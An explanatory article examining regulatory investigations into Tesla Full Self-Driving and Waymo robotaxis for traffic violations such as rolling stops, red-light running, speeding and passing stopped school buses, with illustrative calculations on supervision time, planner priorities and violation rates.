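In October 2025 Tesla released a driving profile called "Mad Max", with higher speeds and more frequent lane changes than its existing "Hurry" profile. Within a day, people had seen cars in this mode rolling through stop signs and exceeding the speed limit by more than 15 mph, according to Electrek's *Tesla brings back 'Mad Max' 'Full Self-Driving' mode that ignores speed limits*. Notebookcheck's *Tesla finally has truly aggressive FSD driving mode to beat traffic* instead reports that the mode stops fully at every sign. Neither outlet reports how many signs the cars passed or how fast they were going at the line. Both could be partly right if the cars usually stop but sometimes don't.

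NHTSA asked Tesla for information about the mode within days, according to Reuters' *US agency asks Tesla about 'Mad Max' driver assistance mode* (2025). As of early December 2026, there is no known published test of how often FSD comes to a full stop in each profile. A tester would only need to drive through a few hundred all-way stops in each profile and record the car's lowest speed at each one.

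Basenor wrote in August 2026 that Tesla designs the current software to stop fully, and that owners sometimes see a "double stop", first at the line and then further forward, where the view is better. The second stop may annoy the person in the car, but it can help the cameras see around obstacles such as a parked van.

Version 15 began reaching early-access users on 21 November 2026. The release notes, reproduced in Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026), mention better detection of road signs but no change in how the car behaves at a stop sign. They also describe looser monitoring of the driver's attention in the faster profiles, which weakens the human safeguard in the kind of mode that has drawn reports of rolling stops. Tesla claims a 25-fold improvement in critical interventions, but Nedelea notes in *Tesla FSD V15 Makes Your Drive Look Like Grand Theft Auto*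 that the company hasn't said what it is comparing the new version with.

Tesla still allows its software to exceed the speed limit by design. Version 15 can slow down for speed cameras, which a car that kept to the limit would have little need to do. If the driver cancels the slowdown twice at the same camera, the car stops slowing there. In June 2026 the Swedish Transport Administration recommended that the European Union withhold approval of FSD until Tesla disables the system's ability to speed, according to Teslarati's *Tesla faces Full Self-Driving pushback in EU over 'speeding'*.

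Some of the speeding is unintended. Jalopnik's *Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' One Step Closer To Recreating Human Driving* reports that the Belgian mobility organisation johanna.be found that FSD sped in 55% of the cases it tested in 30 km/h zones, at an average of 44 km/h. In 90% of those zones, the screen showed a limit of 50 km/h, even when the system had correctly read a 30 km/h sign moments earlier. Disabling the speeding option would not fix that error.

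A fatal crash shows how hard it can be to tell a design choice from a fault. On 6 July 2025, a Tesla Model 3 failed to stop at a stop sign in Buena Vista Township, New Jersey, and hit a Honda, killing its 82-year-old driver. Electrek matched the crash to a report in which Tesla confirmed that driver assistance had been on and recorded a pre-crash speed of 4 mph. That speed could fit either a rolling stop or a car moving off again after stopping, and Electrek doubts it was the speed at impact.

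Electrek infers that the car was probably running FSD because basic Autopilot, Tesla's simpler driver assistance, does not respond to stop signs. That inference is shaky, because the page *Traffic Light and Stop Sign Control* in Tesla's owner's manual describes a stop-sign feature that also works with cruise control. Tesla withheld the crash narrative and software version from the public as confidential business information. Federal investigators may learn more about how Teslas behave at stop signs, because the information request NHTSA sent Tesla in its red-light investigation also covers the stop-sign feature.

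## Teslas at red lights and in the wrong lane

NHTSA opened that investigation (PE25012) on 7 October 2025. It covers about 2.88 million Teslas, essentially every one in the United States that has had the beta or supervised version of FSD. Tesla programmed the rolling stop deliberately, but nobody has suggested that it intended its cars to run red lights or turn into oncoming traffic. Investigators therefore have to work out the cause from complaints, crash reports and Tesla's logs.

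When it opened its investigation, NHTSA had connected 58 incidents with FSD. Fourteen were crashes, and ten of those injured a total of 23 people. Nobody died. The agency drew on 44 complaints from the public, 11 crash reports and three media reports. Tesla filed the crash reports under a federal order that requires carmakers to report certain crashes involving driver assistance.

### What the cars did

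Most of the reports describe one of three errors.

| Error | Complaints | Crash reports | Media reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failing to stop, or stay stopped, at a red light | 18 | 6 | 1 |
| Entering or trying to enter lanes for oncoming traffic | 18 | 2 | 2 |
| Going straight from a turn-only lane, or turning from a lane for straight-on traffic | 6 | 4 | 1 |

The entries in the table add up to 58 only by coincidence, because NHTSA counted some reports under more than one error. The crash reports, for instance, add up to 12, although the agency had only 11. The complaints add up to 42, so at least two of the 44 complaints must have been about something else.

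In all six red-light crash reports, a Tesla drove into a junction against the light and then collided with other vehicles. Four of the crashes caused injuries. The wrong-lane reports are more varied. Some cars entered the opposing lanes during or after a turn, some crossed a double yellow line while going straight, and some tried to turn into a road past wrong-way signs.

Tesla's February 2023 recall was supposed to stop cars from going straight out of turn-only lanes. The investigation opened in October 2025, so at least some of the reported turn-lane errors probably happened after the recall's software update. If so, the repair either did not fully work or did not carry over to later versions of the software.

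By 3 December 2025 the count had grown to 80, made up of 62 complaints, 14 crash reports and four media reports, according to NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), a letter with detailed questions for Tesla. Ott's *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech* reports a rise from 58 incidents to 62 complaints, which understates the increase because the 58 included crash and media reports. Complaints alone rose from 44 to 62. Publicity about the investigation probably prompted some of the new complaints, and the number of complaints doesn't measure the failure rate.

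A complaint is also just one person's account. In one of the 62 complaints, vindecoder.site's *NHTSA ODI #11656974* (2025), a driver wrote that FSD "nearly caused a fatal accident" on her family's trip home from Washington to Boston. NHTSA needs the car's logs to establish what the software did.

### Stopping first and then going

Some of the cars that crashed at red lights had first come to a complete stop. These cars probably responded correctly to the light at first, unless they had only stopped behind another vehicle. They may then have mistaken another lane's green light for their own, which would be a detection failure, or recognized the red light and driven on anyway, which would be a planning failure.

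The screen next to the driver shows the traffic signals that a Tesla detects. Some drivers complained that it showed the wrong signal, which suggests that the car had detected the signal incorrectly. A correct display would not prove that detection worked, because the software that draws the picture may work separately from the software that moves the car. NHTSA asked Tesla to describe any conflicts between the two. For every crash, it also asked for a timeline starting 30 seconds before the first violation, with the signals and lane markings that the software had identified and the movement it had planned.

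### The junction in Joppa

Several of the incidents happened at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland. NHTSA learned this partly from the Maryland Transportation Authority and the State Police, and concluded that the problem "may be repeatable". It did not say how many incidents there were.

If the failures were random, they would rarely happen twice at the same junction. As an invented example, suppose 25 red-light failures are spread at random over 100,000 junctions that Teslas use equally often. The failures form 300 pairs, and each pair has a 1 in 100,000 chance of sharing a junction, so the chance of any repeat is about 0.3%. The real odds are higher because some junctions are much busier than others. Police who have seen one failure may also watch for the next. But several failures at one junction still suggest that something about the place reliably causes the software to make mistakes.

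The cause may be a map error, such as a record that matches a lane with the wrong signal. It could also be the layout of the signals, since the cameras may pick up a signal for the next lane as the car's own if it hangs at an odd angle. In its letter, NHTSA asks which version of the map each car had for the location of the incident and how FSD resolves conflicts between the map and the cameras.

According to NHTSA, Tesla has "taken action to address the issue at this intersection". There is no known public account of what it changed or of any later test of the repair. If Tesla corrected a map, the cars may now drive correctly in Joppa but could still fail at any other junction with the same kind of map error. If the cameras misread the layout, a special rule for Joppa would leave the cars just as likely to misread similar layouts elsewhere. Tesla could look for other affected junctions by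 searching its logs for places where drivers often brake just after FSD sets off from a red light.

### How much a supervising driver can do

Ott reports that Tesla says in its defence that it has repeatedly told drivers the system can't drive by itself and they must be ready to intervene at all times. NHTSA agrees that the driver is responsible but is asking whether FSD sometimes acts too abruptly for supervision to work.

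A rough calculation shows how much time a driver might have. Suppose that a Tesla is waiting at a red light and sets off with acceleration *a*. The driver takes *t* seconds to notice and press the brake, which then slows the car at a rate *b*. Before it stops again, the car travels

*d* = ½*at*² + (*at*)²/2*b*

The first term is the distance covered before the driver brakes, and the second is the braking distance. The following numbers are illustrative. Suppose the nearest lane of cross traffic begins 6 metres past the stop line, the car accelerates gently at 2 m/s², and the brakes slow it at 6 m/s². A driver who reacts in 1.5 seconds stops the car after 3 metres, probably on the pedestrian crossing but short of the traffic. A driver who takes 2.5 seconds stops it after 8.3 metres, more than 2 metres into the lane. If the car accelerates at 3 m/s² instead, the driver has to react within about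 1.6 seconds to keep it out of the lane.

So an attentive driver can often prevent a crash, though not necessarily one with a pedestrian already on the crossing. But the driver may need more than 1.5 seconds to react here. Cars normally set off when the light turns green, so the movement doesn't alarm the driver, who has to look at the signal again, see that it is still red, and realize that the car shouldn't be moving.

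If a car doesn't slow down for a red light, the driver may notice too late to stop it before the line. At 45 mph, or 20 metres per second, a car that brakes comfortably at 3 m/s² has to start about 67 metres before the line. Until then, the driver can't tell whether it will stop. A driver who takes over and brakes hard, at 7 m/s², needs about 59 metres, of which 30 are covered during a reaction time of 1.5 seconds and 29 while braking. That leaves 8 metres, or 0.4 seconds, in which to notice that the car isn't slowing down. A driver who wants to be safe would therefore have to brake before the software has done anything wrong, and would keep interrupting a system that usually does stop.

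Drivers have even less time to correct a mistake when facing oncoming traffic. Two cars 100 metres apart, each travelling toward the other at 40 mph, meet in under three seconds. NHTSA notes that in some reports FSD moved into an opposing lane and gave the driver little notice or opportunity to intervene.

Better warnings would help in some of these cases. Several drivers complained that FSD gave no warning before it acted, and NHTSA, in its letter, asks Tesla to list every alert the system gives when it may be breaking a traffic law. But if the software mistakes a red light for a green one and no other part of the system detects the error, the driver won't get a warning.

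Some evidence favours Tesla. Only three of the 44 complaints at the opening involved a crash. In the others, the driver may have stepped in, or there may have been nothing to hit. Drivers who catch an error in time have less reason to report it, so supervision probably works more often than the complaints suggest. The crash reports can't correct for this, since they leave out every incident in which somebody braked in time.

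The calculations also assume that the driver is watching. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* describes automation complacency, the tendency of people to grow less vigilant when a machine handles routine work well. Improving FSD can therefore make supervision worse, because a driver who hasn't had to correct the car for a month may be less alert than one who has to correct it every ten minutes.

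On 13 October 2026, a Tesla drove into a closed section of freeway in Fairfield, California, and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. The driver reportedly told investigators that he had been asleep with FSD on. Investigators had not confirmed that FSD was active. If it was, it is also unclear why the car's driver monitoring did not respond to a sleeping driver.

NHTSA has separately told Tesla it was concerned about a function that might encourage drowsy drivers to use FSD. The agency asked how Tesla reconciled the function with its manuals, which tell drivers to stay attentive and keep their hands on the wheel.

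Other carmakers have the same problem. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* covers two crashes in San Antonio and Philadelphia in which Ford cars hit stationary vehicles while a human was supposed to be supervising.

### Where the investigation stands

As of early December 2026, there is no known public record of NHTSA closing PE25012 or upgrading it to an engineering analysis. The preliminary evaluation has lasted almost fourteen months, while the agency's target is eight.

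Tesla's requests for more time account for some of the delay. Its answers were originally due on 19 January 2026. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026) gives the company's reasons for the first extension. A keyword search for traffic violations had returned many irrelevant records, and staff still had 8,313 to check by hand, at about 300 a day. Tesla also said it was answering two other large information requests and could process only ten incidents a week in the detail NHTSA wanted. At that pace, the 80 reports NHTSA already had would take eight weeks.

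Electrek (2026) reported a second extension of the deadline for crash video and vehicle data, to 9 March. In March NHTSA gave Tesla until 13 April to describe its tests and software changes, and agreed to limit those answers to the supervised version of FSD. On 20 March, in the last known extension, NHTSA gave the company until 17 April to finish describing the individual crashes.

NHTSA asked Tesla to list every software change related to the violations, estimate each change's effect on safety, and either say it would file a recall or give technical or legal reasons for not filing one. The agency also asked for the miles driven each month with FSD on, which investigators would need to tell whether violations became rarer after an update. The public has not seen these figures.

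Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026) reported in April that NHTSA and Tesla had held a series of meetings about the traffic violations. It also reported that NHTSA had ended a separate investigation into a feature that lets owners move their Teslas by phone. NHTSA had reports of about 100 crashes involving the feature, but closed the case without a recall because the crashes were infrequent, happened at low speed and hurt nobody. Tesla had also improved the feature through updates. The red-light investigation began with far fewer crashes, but they had injured 23 people, so NHTSA would find it harder to close that case on the same grounds.

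### A separate investigation into poor visibility

News stories about FSD sometimes mention an engineering analysis covering 3.2 million cars. That analysis, EA26002, is a separate investigation from PE25012. It concerns cameras with impaired visibility, while many of the cars in PE25012 may have had a clear view of the light.

NHTSA opened the visibility case in October 2024 over four crashes. When it upgraded the case on 18 March 2026, it was examining nine, one of them fatal. FSD relies entirely on cameras, and a Tesla system is supposed to detect when glare, dust or something similar has degraded the cameras' view and alert the driver. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) states that in the crashes it reviewed, this system failed to detect the problem or gave no alert until immediately before impact. In further crashes found in Tesla's answers, FSD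 also lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

Tesla started work on an update in June 2024, one day after it reported the fatal crash of November 2023. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. NHTSA did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. Tesla also said that limits in its data and labelling had kept it from identifying crashes consistently, so the agency believes some crashes may have gone unreported. The same limits could affect the red-light case, which also depends on Tesla to find incidents in its own records.

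The two investigations share a concern about supervision. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) suggests that the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that FSD had reached its limits, or that they had to intervene. Drivers can see that a light is red, but they can't directly tell how badly the sun is dazzling a camera, so they need an alert when that happens. Under NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026), Tesla had until 23 September 2026 to complete several of its answers. NHTSA aims to finish an engineering analysis within 18 months, which in this case means by September 2027.

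### Robotaxis in school zones

Tesla can't blame a supervising driver when one of its robotaxis breaks a traffic rule with nobody at the wheel. Its Cybercab robotaxi, which entered commercial service in Austin on 3 September 2026, has no conventional steering wheel or pedals, according to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026). Tesla's remote staff can drive a car at no more than 10 mph, so they would be little help with one that is speeding.

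On 23 September 2026 NHTSA received a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis exceed the speed limit in active school zones. The agency opened a file on it, DP26010, on 9 October. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) counts four reports, three of which are social media videos that the petitioner supplied. None involves a crash or injury. The petition covers the 2026 Model Y and Cybercab robotaxis, which the agency estimates at about 1,000 vehicles.

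Lambert (2026), in *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones*, suspects that the estimate of the fleet's size reflects the vehicles Tesla has registered with the state of Texas. Far fewer may be carrying passengers. In June, people who track the fleet had counted only a few dozen active cars in Austin, Dallas and Houston, although Tesla has since added the Cybercab.

If the allegation is true, the cause could be harder to find than for an ordinary speeding offence. A school-zone limit applies only at certain times, which a sign may show with printed hours or a flashing light. A car could detect the sign but wrongly calculate that the lower limit was not in force. Tesla might also have set the software to allow some speeding, as it does in the version it sells to drivers. A video taken from the pavement would not show which of these had happened.

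When Tesla launched its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with about a dozen cars, NHTSA asked the company about videos that appeared to show one robotaxi in the wrong lane and another speeding, according to Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Contacts Tesla on Robotaxi Issues Seen in Online Videos* (2025).

Petition DP26010 is still under review, with no known decision as of early December 2026. Lambert calculates that NHTSA has until about 21 January 2027 to grant or deny it. If NHTSA grants it, a formal defect investigation follows, and Tesla would have to explain the speeds without referring to what a driver should have done.

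## Waymo robotaxis that passed stopped school buses

Much more is known about Waymo's school bus violations than about the incidents in the Tesla robotaxi petition, which is based on four reports that Tesla has not publicly explained. Cameras on the buses filmed many of Waymo's violations, Waymo explained one software fault to NHTSA in writing, and the NTSB has reconstructed the events of one morning in Austin almost vehicle by vehicle.

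An American school bus has flashing red lights and a stop sign on a hinged arm that swings out from its left side while children get on or off. On a two-lane road without a median, all 50 states require drivers coming from either direction to stop for the bus, according to *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026). State laws differ on wider and divided roads. Drivers have to stay stopped for a school bus, whereas at an ordinary stop sign they can go once the way is clear. In School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, Kris Hafezizadeh, who runs transport for the Austin school district, says that Waymo's cars treated the bus like an ordinary stop sign and that some didn't stop at all.

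### From Atlanta to Austin

On 22 September 2025, a school bus in Atlanta was letting children off on its right side when a driverless Waymo approached that side from a side street. According to NHTSA, the car stopped, then steered right to clear the bus's front corner, turned left across the front of the bus and drove away down the bus's left side. It passed close to the children and went around the stop arm and the crossing arm, a bar at the front of the bus that makes children walk far enough ahead for the bus driver to see them. NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, PE25013, on 17 October.

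The Atlanta case prompted the Austin Independent School District to review its footage, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times, district says*. The district had cameras on all 519 of its buses. None of its drivers had reported a Waymo, but the videos showed 19 violations between 19 August, the first day of school, and 14 November. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles* reports that, under a city ordinance, each citation goes by post to the vehicle's registered owner, in these cases Waymo.

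On 5 November Waymo assured the district by letter that software updates were in place to solve the problem. The district's lawyers replied on 20 November, in Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code § 12-1-73* (2025), that five of the 19 violations had happened since that letter. In one of them, a student had just crossed in front of a Waymo and was still in the road when the car drove on past the bus. The lawyers demanded that Waymo stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3:00 to 7:00 p.m. until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law.

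The lawyers' evidence didn't yet support their conclusion that the updates were "clearly not working as intended". Waymo installed the update gradually between 5 and 17 November, and the last of the 19 videos dates from 14 November, so some or all of the five cars may still have been running the old software. But if the district reports Waymo's letter accurately, Waymo described the repair as finished on the day the installation began.

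Four days later, Tanya Topka, who heads NHTSA's defects office, asked Waymo in the email *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025) whether it had suspended service as requested, whether it had a software fix and whether it would file a recall. On 5 December Waymo announced that it would recall the software but not suspend service, because it believed the recent fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The school district's police chief, Wayne Sneed, told CNN that Waymo "did not agree with our risk assessment", as Wilkins (2025) reports in *Waymo's Software Patch to Not Run Down Children Getting Off School Buses*.

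There was a case for refusing in late November, because Waymo had just repaired a fault it had identified and no violation on the district's list came after the repair. That case soon weakened. By 1 December Waymo had received its 20th citation of the school year, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025). The district then lent Waymo seven buses from different manufacturers for a four-hour test with two of its cars. Hafezizadeh says Waymo's cars committed another two or three violations after the test. On 19 December one drove through an opposing lane as a child was preparing to cross the street to a bus.

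Koopman suggests in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that, short of a full suspension, Waymo could also have put safety drivers in its cars or used online bus-tracking apps to keep them away from buses. As far as he knows, it did neither. He points out that state regulators did not visibly penalise Waymo. Each citation was for $300, so even two dozen would come to only $7,200.

### Making way for a bus that wasn't leaving

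Waymo filed recall 25E084 with NHTSA on 10 December 2025. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, and Waymo attributed the fault to two parts of the software that worked badly together.

One was a feature that keeps Waymo's cars from blocking what the company calls priority vehicles, such as public buses and school buses. For example, if a robotaxi is in the way of a bus trying to pull out of a narrow street, the robotaxi should move. The feature had been in the software for some time without causing this problem.

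The other was a new method of predicting what other road users intend to do. Waymo included it in a software release dated 20 August, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September. With the new predictions, the software sometimes wrongly treated a robotaxi waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. The robotaxi then drove on to get out of the way while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out.

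A small calculation shows how a changed prediction can reverse a decision. The numbers and the formula are invented and are not Waymo's code. Let *p* be the software's estimate of the probability that the bus is trying to leave and the car is in its way. If the car waits while it is blocking the bus, it incurs a penalty of 20 points. If it moves while the bus is still loading children, it incurs a penalty of 80. The expected penalties are

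waiting: 20 × *p*

moving: 80 × (1 − *p*)

and the planner chooses the lower one.

| Prediction method | *p* | Penalty for waiting | Penalty for moving | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 10% | 2 | 72 | Wait |
| New | 90% | 18 | 8 | Move |

The two expected penalties are equal when *p* is 80%, so the car passes the bus at any higher estimate. The cameras may have detected the stop arm perfectly in both cases. The penalties are also the same in both, with passing a loading bus counted as four times worse than blocking one.

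The mistake in this invented planner is that the penalty for moving shrinks as the estimated probability that the bus is about to leave rises. The law requires a driver to stay stopped while the signals are on, even if he feels sure that the bus is about to go. If the planner instead applied the full 80-point penalty for moving whenever the signals were on, it would always wait, whatever it predicted about the bus, because the penalty for waiting never exceeds 20. Waymo describes a similar fix to its actual software, which no longer prioritizes getting out of another vehicle's way over staying stopped for a bus with its signals on. Waymo's later recall over closed freeway lanes also involved a wrong priority, according to its filing with NHTSA.

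Waymo took eight weeks to repair the school-bus fault across its fleet. In the first event it knows of, on 22 September, a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then drove on. The Atlanta incident happened the same day, but NHTSA says the Atlanta car stopped, so these may have been separate events. In October Waymo's engineers noticed that its cars were passing school buses more often, and they traced the fault. On 30 October a safety committee decided to release the repair ahead of the normal schedule. Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault, all for events between 25 September and 14 November.

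Waymo therefore caught the fault by monitoring its fleet, not by testing the software before release. A team that tests a new prediction method separately from the planner may find that it predicts better on average but miss that it makes the planner drive past school buses. Koopman adds that if the failures were new that autumn, Waymo's earlier miles were a poor guide to how its cars would behave around school buses, because those miles were driven with older software.

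### Would the sensors have protected a child?

Waymo conceded in the recall report that driving past a stopped bus may raise the risk of a collision, but added that no collisions had occurred and that its pedestrian-detecting sensors had kept working. Elon Musk defended Tesla's rolling stops with a similar argument. Both arguments have the same weakness, because working sensors can't detect a child who is completely hidden by a bus. If a child steps out from in front of the bus 3 metres ahead of a car doing 15 mph, the car will cover that distance in less than half a second. Even if the computer reacts at once, the car can't stop in that space, because the brakes need time to work.

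Districts and federal agencies have publicly described about 34 passes in Austin and Atlanta. None involved a collision, but that is only limited reassurance. When an event hasn't happened in *n* independent trials, the upper limit of its probability, with 95% confidence, is about 3/*n*. For 34 passes that is 9%, or one collision in every 11 passes. The real risk is surely far lower, since human drivers pass school buses illegally millions of times a year and very rarely hit a child, but 34 passes are too few to show how much lower it is for a Waymo.

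### Violations the first fault does not explain

The fault described in the recall report can't account for every case. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reports that Atlanta's schools had recorded six cases since May 2025, about three months before the new prediction software was released. Austin recorded 19 cases from the start of the school year in August, but Waymo linked only 12 citations in total to the fault. At least seven of the Austin cases therefore had another cause or lacked enough evidence for Waymo to make the link.

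The recall report describes cars that stopped or slowed for a bus and then moved off too early, but NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show* reports that some of the cars in the Austin footage did not stop. A car that never slows for a bus may have failed to detect the bus or its signals. The update included what Waymo calls other enhancements to behaviour around school buses, which may have been meant for such cases, but Waymo hasn't said what they were.

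By mid-January 2026 the district had counted 24 violations, five more than in its November letter. On 23 January the NTSB opened an investigation, HWY26FH007, into the Austin incidents. That day a Waymo also struck and slightly injured a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, but that case is separate and doesn't appear to have involved a school bus.

### The wrong answer on East Oltorf Street

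On 3 March, the NTSB published a preliminary account of one of the January incidents. At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January, a school bus travelling west stopped in the right-hand lane of East Oltorf Street in Austin to pick up students. The bus had its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. The street has two through lanes in each direction, a left-turn lane and no median. It was daylight and the weather was clear.

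An empty Waymo coming the other way, in the left of the two eastbound through lanes, was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane next to it, going the same way as the bus. The Waymo sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed the bus in the right eastbound lane. A remote assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it followed. There was no crash.

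This looks like a different failure from the one in the recall, in which the software wrongly determined that the car was in the way. On East Oltorf Street, the car stopped correctly and sent an assistant a query about whether the bus's signals were on, but the assistant answered incorrectly. The November repair might not have helped. In the invented calculation, the repaired planner applies an 80-point penalty for moving whenever the bus's signals are on. If an assistant tells the software that the signals are off, the penalty no longer applies and the car can go.

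It is not publicly known why the software needed an assistant's help. The cameras may have picked up the lights without the software being able to interpret them. Waymo has since worked with the district on tests to understand the lighting patterns of stop arms, which suggests that the software may have trouble interpreting these signals. Three cars driving past may also have made the software less certain that the signals were on. It is also not known what the assistant could see, how long the answer took or whether the software checked it against its own data. This car accepted the assistant's answer, though Waymo says its cars can reject one.

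On 3 December, nearly six weeks before the incident, NHTSA asked Waymo to describe the role of remote assistance around stopped school buses and the criteria by which the software or an assistant may decide that a car can proceed (*Information Request ID PE25013-1*, 2025). Waymo's answer is not public.

School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026) goes further in its headline than the NTSB did. The NTSB calls its information preliminary and has not determined a probable cause. The article's own text contradicts the headline, correctly saying that the investigation is still going on. "Human error" would also be an incomplete explanation, because although the assistant made a mistake, Waymo designed a system in which one mistaken word could send a car past a loading bus.

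Mistakes of this kind become likely when a fleet is large. As an invented example, suppose Waymo's cars meet 5,000 stopped school buses a week and request help with one in 50 of them. If assistants answer 99% of those 100 requests correctly, one car a week still gets the wrong answer. Waymo could require a second assistant to agree before a car passes anything that might be a school bus, or it could have the car wait whenever its sensors detect a stop arm. Either rule would sometimes hold up traffic behind the car, but rarely for long, because the bus leaves once the children are on board.

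### Do human drivers do any better?

Five human drivers also passed the bus on East Oltorf Street, four of them before the Waymo did. The NTSB doesn't say whether they failed to notice the signals or chose to pass anyway.

Humans commit nearly all the violations in Austin. The district had mailed more than 6,700 school-bus citations since August 2025, according to NewsNation's report on the 19 videos. Waymo's share was about 0.3%. Nationwide, drivers illegally pass school buses an estimated 42 million times a year, according to an association of state school-transport officials cited by Blad. That estimate is rough because it comes from surveys.

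KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping for school buses* (2025) reports that Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said after the November update that the cars' performance had reached "a level better than human drivers". In January he said that Waymo's cars safely handled thousands of school-bus encounters every week. Koopman disputes the comparison with human drivers and roughly estimates that Waymo's cars break the law at school buses perhaps ten times as often as people do.

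Neither side has published enough data to settle it. Waymo's 0.3% of the violations has to be compared with its share of the encounters:

relative rate = share of violations ÷ share of encounters

If one in 350 vehicles that met a stopped school bus in Austin was a Waymo, Waymos passed stopped buses at the same rate as other vehicles. Koopman suspects their rate was ten times as high, which would be true if only one in 3,500 was a Waymo.

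Reasonable guesses about traffic can put Waymo's rate well above the human one or close to it, so they can't settle the comparison. Suppose, with invented inputs, that Waymo had 200 cars in Austin and residents had 600,000. Waymo would then own one car in 3,000, and its rate would be about nine times the human one. But a robotaxi works for much of the day, while most private cars are parked. If each Waymo spent eight times as long on the road as a private car, Waymo would account for about one in 375 of the cars in traffic, and its rate would be almost the same as the human one. That adjustment is probably too generous to Waymo, since many residents are also driving when school buses run.

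Peña's figure doesn't settle the matter either, because his thousands of encounters cover the whole United States. Dividing Austin's 1.5 violations a week by that number gives a very low rate, but only because it compares one city's violations with encounters nationwide.

Calculating a fair rate would require counting how often a Waymo or a human driver met a bus with its signals on, was legally required to stop and had room to drive past. A driver stuck behind a stopped car has no chance to break the rule. In December 2025, NHTSA asked Waymo how many times each of its vehicles had encountered a stopped school bus. Human encounters are harder to count because stop-arm cameras are meant to record drivers who fail to stop. Researchers would have to review continuous video from a sample of bus stops and also count the drivers who stopped. They would then have to compare the two groups on the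 same roads at the same hours and separate Waymo's cases by software version. Recording speed would also help, because a car that passes at 5 mph is less dangerous than one that passes at 35 mph.

Koopman also argues that a human who committed dozens of school-bus violations would probably have lost their licence, so regulators should consider a points system for driverless cars. But Waymo's software was driving about two million miles a week in late 2025, roughly as much as 8,000 ordinary American drivers. That many people could easily collect 24 violations between them in a few months without anyone thinking them unusually dangerous. The comparison with a human driver works better for what happened after the violations came to light. Hafezizadeh says Austin has seen fewer repeat offenders since the cameras arrived, and Koopman puts the share of drivers who offend again at only 2%, whereas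 Waymo had received 19 citations by late November and received more that winter.

One of Koopman's readers replied that a few rare failures might be acceptable if driverless cars prevent many deaths overall. But Waymo could have stopped its cars from operating near school buses for a few weeks and kept them on the road elsewhere.

### Did the repair hold?

On 25 March 2026, a Waymo passed another Austin school bus while children were getting on, and the NTSB added the incident to its investigation, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin school bus* (2026). The NTSB is also reviewing a case in which Waymos drove past lowered railway crossing arms in the city.

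On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened recall query RQ26006, which covers 2,895 vehicles and replaces preliminary evaluation PE25013, now closed. The agency said that most of the incidents it identified during that evaluation happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo finished installing the repair. NHTSA will use the query to determine whether the repair was adequate and what caused the later incidents.

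The agency's statement is hard to reconcile with the public counts. Before 17 November, Austin had recorded 19 violations and Atlanta six, a total of 25. Since then, the known cases are five more in Austin by mid-January, perhaps three more in Atlanta, and the one in March. If NHTSA included all 25 early cases, it must know of at least 26 later ones, nearly three times as many as districts and news outlets have reported. The unreported cases would probably come from Waymo's own records. Alternatively, NHTSA may have left out some of the early cases. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) notes that the agency's summary lists eight citations from Austin but withholds the total as confidential.

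The repair may have reduced the rate of incidents even if most of them came after it, because the period after it was much longer than the period before. To use invented numbers, if there were 26 incidents in the three months of school before the repair and 30 in the nine months of school after it, the rate would have fallen from almost nine a month to just over three, a drop of more than 60%.

The Austin figures for the first two months are consistent with some improvement but don't prove it. The district recorded five violations in five or six weeks of school, excluding holidays. That is a little under one a week, compared with 1.5 a week before. If the rate had stayed at 1.5, the chance of five or fewer violations would still have been about one in six.

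Waymo's best evidence is more recent. The company says that its cars now behave much better around school buses and that it has had no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). If that is correct, Waymo got through about the first 12 weeks of a new school year without a citation, compared with 19 in Austin alone over the same weeks of 2025. If citations happen independently and *λ* are expected, the chance of getting none is e^(−*λ*). At the old rate, Waymo would have received an average of 18 citations in Austin in 12 weeks, and the chance of none would be practically zero. The chance would be about one in 400 at a rate of one citation every two weeks, and about one in seven at one every six weeks. So the cars have almost certainly improved, but occasional violations could still be occurring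 at a rate too low for 12 weeks to reveal.

Citations also count only the violations that somebody recorded. Austin has cameras on every bus, but Koopman says that the reports from Atlanta depend on people who happen to catch a robotaxi passing a stopped bus. Los Angeles' school district told Blad that it had no documented incidents, which may mean that none happened or that nobody filmed them. Austin also had no reports of Waymos passing its buses before it checked its videos.

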